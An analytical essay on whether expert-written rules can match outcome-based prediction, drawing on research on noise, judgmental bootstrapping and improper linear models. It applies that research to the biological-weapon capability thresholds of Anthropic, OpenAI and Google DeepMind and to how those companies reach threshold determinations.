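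Experts can work for years without learning how their predictions turned out. Hasman describes a study in which emergency department residents were more than 90 percent confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans, although fewer than 60 percent of the diagnoses were correct. The people who write a rule need feedback on its results, as do the people who use it. The Leeds group could improve their program because surgeons found out what was wrong with the patient. The developers of APACHE, an intensive-care score whose later version outperformed physicians, also had feedback, because hospitals know which patients leave alive.

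Ontario's tool also came from a panel that had drawn on research, so a sound basis in research does not explain the difference by itself. Barber and colleagues note that several of the tool's items were common predictors of repeated maltreatment. But Wittman checked her scale against outcomes, while Ontario adopted its tool before such a check. A study published nine years later found the tool's overall ratings unreliable and could not show that they predicted anything.

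## Which expert errors does a written rule remove, and which does it keep?

Everyone who follows an expert-written rule reaches the same answer, so the rule removes the disagreement that arises when experts judge the same case separately. But it keeps any mistake the experts share. An organization therefore gains more accuracy from writing down its experts' view when more of their error comes from disagreement.

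### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the arithmetic in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. *Bias* is the average error of a set of judgments, in one direction. *Noise* is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same case, which we can measure by their standard deviation. To get the total error, square each judgment's error and take the average. The result always splits into two parts:

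$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{noise}^2$$

Suppose two underwriters price the same insurance policy, and the right premium is $100. One quotes $118 and the other $102. Their errors are $18 and $2, which average to a bias of $10. Each quote is $8 from the average quote, so the noise is $8. The mean squared error is 10² + 8² = 164. If the insurer replaces the underwriters with a rule that sets the premium at their average of $110, the noise disappears and the mean squared error falls to 100.

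Now suppose both underwriters quote $10 more. The bias is now 20, the noise is still 8, and the error is 400 + 64 = 464. A rule that sets the premium at their new average of $120 lowers the error only to 400. It still removes 64, but that is now 14 percent of the error instead of 39 percent.

Both calculations hold only if the rule matches the experts' average view exactly. If the person who drafts the first rule misunderstands the underwriters and writes $117 instead of $110, the rule's squared error is 289, compared with 164 for the underwriters without a rule. Any premium above about $112.80 would be worse than having no rule, so a drafting error of $3 in the wrong direction cancels the whole benefit of consistency. Something similar may have happened in Leeds, where the diagnostic program that used clinicians' estimates did worse than the clinicians.

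Noise can be very large. Kahneman describes an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters' judgments of the same case to vary by about 10 percent, but they varied by about 55 percent. The company could measure this without knowing the right premium, by giving the same cases to several people and comparing their answers, which Kahneman calls a noise audit. A noise audit can't detect bias, because underwriters who all quote $40 too much would still agree with each other.

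Kahneman suspects that noise is often the bigger problem. He cites the Apgar score, a short checklist for judging newborns' health, as a rule that removes almost all of it. But a rule reduces noise only while people follow it. Sentencing guidelines introduced in the United States in 1984 reduced the differences between judges' sentences for similar crimes. The guidelines became advisory in 2005, and Kahneman says the noise then returned to roughly its previous level.

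### Replacing a judge with a formula

Bias and noise are distinct in theory but mixed together in an expert's judgments. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tried to remove the noise from the judgments of 29 psychologists who had been less accurate than his rule at telling psychotic from neurotic patients. He reasoned that clinicians have good and bad days, get bored or tired, and may give different answers to the same profile, and that this variation can only make them less accurate. A formula that captured a clinician's usual way of judging, without the variation, might therefore be more accurate than the clinician.

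The method, now called *judgmental bootstrapping*, fits a formula to an expert's past judgments and uses the formula in the expert's place. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 questionnaire scales that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings of the 861 patients. Goldberg used the patients' actual diagnoses only afterward, to compare each formula's accuracy with that of the psychologist whose ratings it was fitted to.

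On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions correlated .31. In 25 of the 29 comparisons, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half the patients and tested them on the other half, they were more accurate in 86 percent of comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 percent.

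An equation from earlier research on judgment shows where the improvement came from. The accuracy of a judge, $r_a$, is

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the inputs predicts the outcome, and $G$ is how closely the judge's own formula agrees with that sum. $R_s$ is how closely the judge sticks to his formula. $C$ measures whether his departures from it predict any part of the outcome that a weighted sum misses. The formula alone has an accuracy of $G R_e$, because applying it without departures makes $R_s$ equal to 1.

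For the average psychologist, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08. The formula's accuracy was therefore .68 × .46 = .31. The psychologist's inconsistency reduced this to .31 × .77, or about .24. His departures from the formula then added about .05, which brings the total close to the .28 that Goldberg measured. So the psychologists noticed something that the formulas left out, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from it. In one of the seven groups of patients, however, the psychologists were more accurate than their formulas, by .20 to .13.

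The improvement was small, and it did little for the weakest judges. Fitting a formula to a poor judge mostly makes the judgments more consistent, but they remain inaccurate. The least accurate psychologist had a correlation of .14 and the least accurate formula .16, compared with .43 for the most accurate formula.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient worked better. In Goldberg's data, the averages correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to them did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had removed most of the inconsistency and many of the psychologists' individual quirks, while keeping whatever they had noticed that the formula missed. Goldberg thought averaging was usually too expensive because every judge has to read every case. That is a serious objection with 861 patients, but much less so for a company that judges a few new AI models a year. If noise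 is the main worry, the company could have several experts assess each model separately and average their answers.

Neither method corrects an error that all the judges make. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that if judges have "common misconceptions" about a piece of information, a formula that imitates them will also give it the wrong weight.

### Why crude weights work

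A formula fitted to a judge's decisions seems to preserve his skill while removing his lapses. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that the judge's skill contributes less to the formula's success than people thought. He and his colleague Corrigan had tested this in 1974 by replacing the judges' weights with random ones.

Their random formulas are an extreme case of the *improper linear model*, a weighted sum whose weights nobody has optimized on outcome data. Dawes and Corrigan first put the variables on a common scale, since adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would be meaningless. They then gave each variable the sign they expected it to have, so a higher aptitude score, for example, always counted in a student's favor. Only the size of each weight was random. They made 10,000 formulas for each data set.

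One data set came from the University of Illinois, where 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from 10 measures, including aptitude scores, college grades and peer ratings. The table shows the correlations between prediction and outcome for these grades and for Goldberg's patients.

| Source of the prediction | Illinois grades | Psychosis or neurosis |
|---|---|---|
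| Judges, on average | .33 | .28 |
| Formulas fitted to the judges | .50 | .31 |
| Random weights with the expected signs | .51 | .30 |
| Equal weights | .60 | .34 |
| Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases | .57 | .46 |

The formulas fitted to the judges' decisions did no better than formulas with random weights, and formulas with equal weights did better than both. Bootstrapping (replacing the judges with formulas fitted to their decisions) worked in these studies mainly because the judges were right about whether each factor raised or lowered the outcome, and the formulas were consistent.

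The sizes of the weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to rise and fall together. Take two uncorrelated variables, *X* and *Y*, on the same scale. The sum *X* + 2*Y* gives *Y* twice the weight of *X*, and 2*X* + *Y* does the reverse, yet the two sums correlate .80. If *X* and *Y* correlate .50, as related measures of ability might, the sums correlate .93. Getting a sign wrong is much worse. With uncorrelated variables, *X* + 2*Y* and *X* − 2*Y* correlate −.60, so they rank cases in roughly opposite orders.

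Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones when data are scarce, because fitted weights reflect chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes estimates that a researcher needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones. The Illinois study had nine cases per variable, and equal weights predicted better. Fitted weights were clearly better in Goldberg's study, which had about 78.

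Goldberg's five-scale rule, in which every weight is plus or minus one, correlated .44 with the diagnoses, almost as high as the best possible weighted sum. Equal weights on all 11 scales reached only .34. Most of the improvement therefore came from using outcomes to choose the scales and their signs, and hardly any from fine-tuning the weights.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms on average, and formulas fitted to their judgments were right about 72 percent. Goldberg reanalyzed the data after rescaling some skewed financial ratios and found that 72 percent of the formulas beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly predicted the outcome for 80 percent of the firms, so someone who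 picks the right variable may not need a formula.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the random-weight test with paid experts. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, using interviews, exercises and tests, then gave an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. They also combined each candidate's seven ratings using 10,000 sets of random positive weights.

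In the three samples, the psychologists' overall ratings correlated .17, .16 and .13 with job performance. Applying the same random weights to every candidate gave average correlations of .18, .34 and .24, and beat the psychologists in 77 percent of the draws in the first sample and in every draw in the other two. When Yu and Kuncel drew new random weights for each candidate, the averages fell to .09, .16 and .12. The psychologists therefore did better than guessing at new weights each time, but only barely in the second sample.

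These results are the best argument that experts can write good AI thresholds without outcome data. If models with random weights can predict better than trained psychologists, it may not matter much that nobody has fitted a threshold to past disasters. Dawes recommended improper models for cases where the outcome can't be measured. His example was graduate admissions, where the aim is a successful career decades later. We can't measure that in time, but we have a fair idea of what helps, so we can add up those factors instead of relying on a reader's impression of the file.

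Dawes also describes a decision in Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Researchers asked the policymakers what mattered to them and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on those points. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, the researchers used equal ones. According to the experts' ratings, the chosen bullet was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury. The city council accepted it. Dawes mentions no later count of injuries, so the case shows that such a rule can settle a dispute but doesn't show whether it predicted correctly.

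### From weighted sums to written thresholds

The studies by Dawes, Goldberg, and Yu and Kuncel all measured accuracy by correlation, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply their results to thresholds. Correlation measures whether higher predictions go with higher outcomes, so a constant bias doesn't affect it. If the underwriters in the earlier example added $10 to every quote, their quotes would correlate with the right premiums exactly as well as before.

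Goldberg chose correlation partly for this reason. His psychologists had to spread their ratings over a fixed scale, so those who greatly overestimated how common psychosis was did not score worse for it. Critics of Dawes objected that correlation ignores how much harm different mistakes do, such as turning away a qualified student. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative. A university with 20 places needs to find the best 20 applicants, so it only needs a good ranking.

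An AI developer applying a capability threshold must instead decide whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards, and ranking its models by danger won't answer that. The direction of a threshold such as OpenAI's for biology is probably right, since a model that gives novices more help with weapons is more dangerous than one that gives less. It is harder to decide how much help is too much. Random weights with the right signs don't help with that decision, because a rule can rank every model correctly and still have its cut-off in the wrong place.

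A threshold also lacks some of the protection against error that comes from adding up many variables. A mistake about one variable in a sum of 10 has a limited effect on the total, but if a policy describes one level of ability in one sentence, a mistake about that level affects every decision the sentence governs. And Yu and Kuncel applied their random weights to ratings that psychologists had made after meeting each candidate, so experts had already done most of the assessment before the formula combined the ratings.

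Bootstrapping also has the advantage of drawing on a record of real decisions. Goldberg had 861 ratings from each psychologist, and his method became less reliable as he used fewer of them. In the group of 200 patients whom the psychologists judged most accurately, every formula beat its psychologist when Goldberg used all 200 cases, but only 62 percent of comparisons favored the formula when he fitted it to 33. When experts write a threshold for a capability that no model yet has, they have no past decisions to draw on and must say in advance how they would judge.

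In Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1983), *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II*, two rheumatologists, who treat diseases of the joints, judged how active the disease was in real patients and in written descriptions of patients. Formulas with only three clinical variables accounted for over 94 percent of the variation in their judgments. The formulas differed markedly from each other and from how the two doctors thought they were making their judgments.

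In a larger study, *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues, 1986), researchers asked 89 British and Australian specialists how much importance they gave to different signs and laboratory results. Their answers varied very widely. Predictions based on each doctor's stated weights explained only 39 percent of the variation in that doctor's judgments of written cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1983 figure, because the researchers fitted the 1983 formulas to the judgments they were explaining. Still, asking doctors how they judge is clearly a poor substitute for observing their judgments.

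Some of this gap must be noise. In Kirwan, Chaput De Saintonge and colleagues, *Clinical judgement analysis*, some rheumatologists applied their own policies so inconsistently that they disagreed with colleagues who had similar ones. Even accurate weights wouldn't predict such a doctor's judgments very well. People can also describe some policies better than others. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* reports that stated and fitted weights gave very similar predictions when people's stated policies were close to a simple sum.

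These studies tested whether doctors' stated weights matched their judgments, not whether the weights predicted what happened to patients. Dawes's results suggest that the wrong weights might have made a ranking of patients only slightly less accurate, as long as the signs were right. Still, experts who agree on the wording of a threshold may find, when they see a real model, that they would have set the threshold elsewhere. The wording then contains the kind of drafting error that made the $117 premium worse than no rule.

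### When the same error repeats

A person who judges each case separately will make different mistakes at different times, while someone who follows a rule repeats any mistake in the rule every time it applies. Which is worse depends on the consequences of the mistakes.

Suppose five AI developers each have a dangerous model, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one model is judged safe but only a 0.03 percent chance that all five are. If they all copy the same threshold, which has a 20 percent chance of being too lax, there is a 20 percent chance that all five models are judged safe and an 80 percent chance that none is. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

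In this example, copying is safer if a single failure would be catastrophic, but independence is better if one failure would be survivable and would warn the others. People can also compare independent drafts. When two companies set different thresholds, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, and someone may ask which. Identical wording removes this warning sign and can look like evidence that the experts agree. Ontario's children's aid societies were in this position when they all adopted the same untested tool.

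Rules can also become less accurate as the world changes, as the Illinois parole table did until new outcomes allowed Ohlin to correct it. Experts who write an AI threshold have to guess which features of models will matter and what other tools people will have. If a new kind of system becomes dangerous in a way they didn't anticipate, it may never meet the written description, and then the rule won't require any action.

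A person can notice a relevant fact that a written rule leaves out. Meehl called such facts "broken-leg" cues, after the example of a formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the movies but doesn't include the fact that he has just broken his leg. Yu and Kuncel accept that mechanical methods cannot account for rare events they don't include. But they argue that experts still do worse over the long run, because such events are rare and people see exceptions where there are none. This argument is convincing for hiring, where each year's candidates are much like the last year's, but less so for AI, whose abilities change every few months, because nobody knows how rare the exceptions will be.

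Defenders of written rules can reply that an error a rule preserves is at least visible. Anyone can read the rule, try it on new cases and argue for a change, whereas a private judgment leaves much less to examine. The rheumatologists could not have corrected their weights by thinking about them, because they didn't know what the weights were. The Ontario tool also supports this reply, because researchers could find its weakest part only by going through the scores caseworkers had written down.

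People can make some of these checks before any outcomes exist. Several evaluators can apply the same threshold to the same hypothetical model and see whether they agree. They can also compare the rule's result with the judgment experts would have made about that model without the rule. A large gap would reveal a drafting error. But if the two match, both may still be wrong, and only outcome data could show that.

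Visible errors can also lead people to abandon a good rule. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula because it made "obvious errors," although he knew of no clinician who had done better. The staff could see each of the formula's mistakes but had no similar count of their own, so they could not compare the two fairly.

Correcting a rule requires some way of knowing that the new version is better. AI developers can rewrite their policies at any time, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and a rewrite may well clarify wording or account for new kinds of models. But without outcome data, the people revising a threshold are still choosing between expert opinions, and they can move it further from the right place as easily as closer to it.

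## How do AI developers arrive at their capability thresholds?

A capability threshold starts as a worry about what people might do with a future model. To write the threshold, a developer has to decide which disaster to plan for, what currently prevents it, how much help from a model would be too much, and how to test for that help. AI developers answer most of these questions by judgment, whereas Burgess answered the corresponding questions about parole by counting cases in prison files.

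Biological weapons are the best-documented example. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, reproduces the thresholds of six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). All six companies' thresholds cover help with such weapons.

### From a worry to a threshold

The first step is *threat modeling*, which AI developers adapted from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how it works. Analysts may begin with a disaster, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back to what a model could contribute, or begin with a model's capabilities and ask how someone could misuse them. They survey experts, hold workshops with biosecurity specialists, run tabletop exercises and study the history of similar technologies.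 They end up with a scenario that describes an attacker, the tasks he would have to complete, and which of them a model could help with.

The Forum asks whether there is a credible path to extreme harm, whereas an actuary would rank the scenarios by how often each had happened. In its view, a path can be credible even if an attack is unlikely. The Forum acknowledges that developers have only "limited evidence" for judging such paths and have to avoid becoming too speculative, but each company decides for itself what counts as too speculative.

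Experts then identify what holds attackers back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, names "scarce human expertise" as the main barrier to developing new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the policy's threshold for these weapons if it can replace that expertise.

How much a model's help with expertise raises the risk of an attack depends on a factual question, whether expertise is the main barrier. Suppose an attacker needs both know-how and successful laboratory work, and 1 percent of attempts succeed. If 5 percent of attackers have the know-how and 20 percent of those manage the laboratory work, a model that raises the first figure to 50 percent makes success ten times as likely. If instead 50 percent already have the know-how and only 2 percent of those manage the laboratory work, even a model that gave everyone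 the know-how would only double the success rate. The initial success rate is 1 percent in both cases, so developers would need records of where past attempts failed to tell the cases apart. Without enough of those records, they have to rely on experts' opinions about which case is closer to the truth.

The Forum warns that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether to investigate further or add safeguards.

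Developers then decide how much ability is too much. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the clearest account of how to do this. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

A threshold is easy to state for an ability that a model either has or lacks, but help with a weapon comes in degrees, so the policies use words such as "significant," "meaningful" and "material." The Forum concedes that these words are ambiguous, which leaves each developer to decide how much help is acceptable and makes companies' standards hard to compare. If outcome data existed, a developer could at least look up how much the rate of successful attacks rose with each level of help.

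Finally, developers have to choose the tests. They test for abilities they think an attacker would need, because they can't ask novices to build a real weapon and count how many succeed. The Forum suggests testing whether a model can reason like an expert about possible threats, carry out biological research by itself, or help someone acquire materials, design a weapon or release it. The tests include sets of questions, laboratory tasks, sessions in which biosafety experts probe the model for dangerous answers, and *uplift studies*, which compare what people achieve with and without the model.

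OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, describes many of its tests as "proxies." OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, but accepts that such a score is not proof. Anthropic does not commit to particular tests because it thinks AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify them in detail beforehand.

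According to the Forum, how test results translate into risk is still an open question. The Leeds researchers found the link between a physical sign and a disease by counting patients, but no such count links a high score on a biology test to risk.

### The wording at three companies

The table compares three companies' thresholds for helping people who are not experts to make biological weapons.

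| | Who gets the help | What it makes possible | How much help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and deploying them | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
| **OpenAI, May 2026** | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
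| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | An actor with few resources | A substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event | "Significantly assist" | Not stated |

OpenAI's entry restates the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's entry comes from version 2.0 of its framework and may be out of date. The company announced in September 2025 that it had sharpened its definitions (Google DeepMind, 2025), and it published version 3.1 in April 2026.

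All three companies are worried about much the same thing, but their thresholds differ. A model meets Anthropic's threshold only if it can help someone both make and deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's requires only that a novice can create a known threat with a model's help, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold before Anthropic's.

The last column of the table can matter more than the others. Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25 percent with today's tools, and 30 percent with a new model. The model adds 20 percentage points to the 2021 figure but only five to today's. A company that considers a 10-point increase significant would add safeguards if it compared the model with the tools of 2021, but not if it compared the model with today's tools.

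Companies compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. In 2025 Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft used whatever was available at the time. The Forum points out that a company that always compares with current tools may never see a large increase in risk, even if many small increases add up to a serious danger, a problem it calls "risk creep." Comparing with a fixed year avoids this problem but doesn't account for other changes in the world, and it can hold a careful company to a standard its competitors have abandoned.

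Anthropic has tried to be more exact in its threshold for new kinds of weapons. A model meets the threshold if it could help a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and the baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These details make the threshold easier to apply, but Anthropic gives no calculation behind any of them.

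A model reaches OpenAI's corresponding level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use tools and equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A model that could make a known pathogen in an automated laboratory would meet the second description, but it might not meet Anthropic's, which concerns new weapons and the shortage of people who can design them. The two companies seem to differ somewhat on what currently protects the world.

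The expert views behind a threshold can change. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Ohlin could correct the Illinois parole table with new violation rates, but Anthropic's experts changed the threshold to match their own account of the danger.

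Anthropic also revised the wording of its February 2026 threshold for automated AI research, which referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. If AI systems improve ninefold in a normal year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, two years' progress in one means an 81-fold improvement, which doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve.

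### Why developers don't wait for data

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, explains why companies settled on capability thresholds. A *risk threshold*, which limits the probability and severity of harm, would be closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators can set such limits because they have data on how aircraft fail. Setting them for AI is harder, according to the Forum, because of the "lack of historical data," the possibility of entirely new kinds of failure, and the difficulty of modeling how society will use the systems. A *compute threshold*, based on the computing power used to train a model, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The Forum considers capability thresholds a compromise, since they are easier to measure than risk and closer to harm than computing power. Its June 2025 paper adds that when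 developers do quantify risk, they often get the numbers by consulting experts.

OpenAI may soon choose a different compromise. In August 2026 Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted the same day, refers to the July security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest cybersecurity level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework on September 1. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on November 18, describes new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development, but OpenAI had apparently not published a rewritten framework by the end of that month.

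It did publish a proposal for thresholds that the whole industry would share. As News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behavior. To measure capability, OpenAI suggested using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

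$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of pieces. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in 10 has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to five.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes several problems with this measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture how much a model improves when it reasons step by step. Outsiders also can't check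 OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Perplexity is a precise number, but someone would still have to decide what score is dangerous. Experts can at least explain why they think a novice with a capable assistant is a threat, but it would be much harder to explain why a perplexity of five is.

The best argument for letting experts write thresholds is that outcome data would arrive too late. Dawes estimated that fitting a rule takes 15 or 20 cases per variable, so a rule with only five variables would require 75 to 100 cases with known outcomes, some of them successful attacks. The Forum stresses that the harm could be immediate and irreversible, which may leave no time to add safeguards after the first case. A threshold written in advance gives a company time to build those safeguards. It also gives employees and outsiders a standard to cite if the company wants to release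 a dangerous model. The Forum warns that decisions may become more ad hoc without one.

Experts also know some things from experience. Biologists who grow microbes for vaccines know many of the steps involved and have seen beginners fail at some of them. They don't need a table of past attacks to work out that an attack will fail if the attacker can't complete a necessary step and a model can't help him with it. Their knowledge resembles that of the heart specialists whose probability estimates were generally reliable.

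Estimating how much a model would raise a novice's chance of success is harder, and more like the task the Leeds clinicians did badly. Biologists may know what an attacker has to do without knowing how many more attackers would succeed with a chatbot's help. This is a good reason to trust experts' list of steps more than their view of how much help is too much.

Companies therefore need thresholds before there are outcome data, but the ones they have set may be in the wrong place. For now, it makes sense to err on the strict side, because a threshold that is somewhat too strict leads to extra tests and safeguards, while one that is too lax could allow a catastrophe.

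### What agreement among experts is worth

The companies' thresholds for biological weapons are so similar that the Forum calls them an "emerging consensus." This agreement is much more reassuring if the experts arrived at their thresholds independently than if they learned them from each other.

The largest survey on the subject is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative released in August 2025. Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts in the fall of 2024, and 166 took part. Of those invited, 268 belonged to an expert network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The other 111 were AI researchers at leading institutions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They had a median of 2,250 citations.

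Of the participants who described themselves, about a fifth worked in the private sector, and nearly half lived in the United States or Britain. The researchers chose people for their knowledge of AI and AI policy, so many of them may have known little about biological weapons. Participation fell as the survey went on, with about 130 people answering the question on how to justify thresholds and 118 answering the one on the difficulties of setting them.

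Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They were most opposed to letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). Companies come close to doing this in their policies, since they consult outside experts but make the final decision themselves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, similarly criticizes that policy for still relying too much on internal judgment, though it considers the policy improved.

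Participants agreed that capability thresholds should be based on threat models (1.05) and, less strongly, on uplift studies (0.61). They also agreed that the lack of agreed threat models makes thresholds hard to set (1.06), so they were recommending a basis that they thought many risks still lacked. They also worried about the limits of current tests, though people in the private sector worried less (0.67) than the others (1.46).

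Schuett and colleagues caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Their survey also covered how people should set thresholds, not where any particular one should lie. It is good evidence of which procedures these experts would accept, but not of whether OpenAI or Anthropic has described the right level of help with a weapon.

If all the experts did agree on a level, the value of their agreement would depend on how far they share the same errors. Suppose each of $n$ experts estimates the right level, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

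$$n_{\text{independent}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

experts whose errors are unrelated. With six companies and a correlation of .80, this comes to 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2 independent opinions. Adding more people hardly helps. Even at a correlation of .50, all 166 participants in a survey would be worth about two independent experts.

Nobody can measure this correlation for AI thresholds, because that would require knowing the right answer, but there are reasons to think it is high. The Forum bases its consensus on discussions among its member companies and other biosafety experts, so the companies had talked to each other and to many of the same specialists. OpenAI says its approach draws on a proposal for such policies by the research organization METR, and that it uses the Forum's advice in identifying risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also acknowledges the influence of the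 "broader conversation" about these policies.

It does no harm for AI developers to rely on the same sources when those sources are right. Biologists agree on how to grow a virus because many of them have done it, so six companies that asked the same competent virologist would all get a correct answer. Shared sources are more of a problem for claims that nobody has tested, such as the claim that expertise is the main barrier to making a new weapon. If that claim is wrong, every company that relied on it will have made the same mistake.

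Outsiders are unlikely to find such a mistake by reading the policies. According to Schuett and colleagues, much of the existing threat modeling is not public, and there is often no clear explanation of why a model above a given threshold would be dangerous. Companies have good reason to keep some of this work secret, since a detailed account of what holds attackers back would help them. But companies could still ask independent specialists who had no part in the earlier discussions to name the main barriers, and then show them the confidential work.

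## Are capability thresholds applied as rules or by judgment?

Experts wrote the capability thresholds without outcome data, so the thresholds fail one of the two conditions that Dawes, Faust and Meehl set for an actuarial rule. They could still meet the other, which is that the rule must work automatically, without discretion. Wittman's scale for schizophrenia patients met it even though she chose the weights by judgment. A threshold that worked automatically would at least remove the noise from a company's decisions. Whether a threshold works automatically depends on how the company gets from its test results to a *threshold determination*, the decision that a model has or has not reached the threshold.

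### How a company reaches a determination

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers whether its models have crossed any threshold. Other employees criticize the draft, and outside experts usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application." The board normally learns of the decision afterward. It has to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

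At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI has cheap tests that it can run often and less frequent "deep dives," but AI Lab Watch points out that the framework gives no details of either. AI Lab Watch also predicts that leadership would prevail if the advisers objected. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group might not see all of them.

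Neither company's policy contains a formula for combining the results. People read the scores, the experts' reports and the objections and decide what they add up to, which is clinical judgment. This resembles Ontario's child protection tool, whose weakest part was the caseworker's overall rating. The AI companies' specialists have far more time for each case than a caseworker does, but they usually make each determination only once, so nobody can see how much a second group with the same evidence would disagree.

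Other parts of the policies are closer to mechanical. From October 2024, Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment when a model's *effective compute*, which combines computing power with efficiency gains, had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements made after training had accumulated. Anyone with the figures could work out whether new tests were due, but interpreting the results left much more room for judgment.

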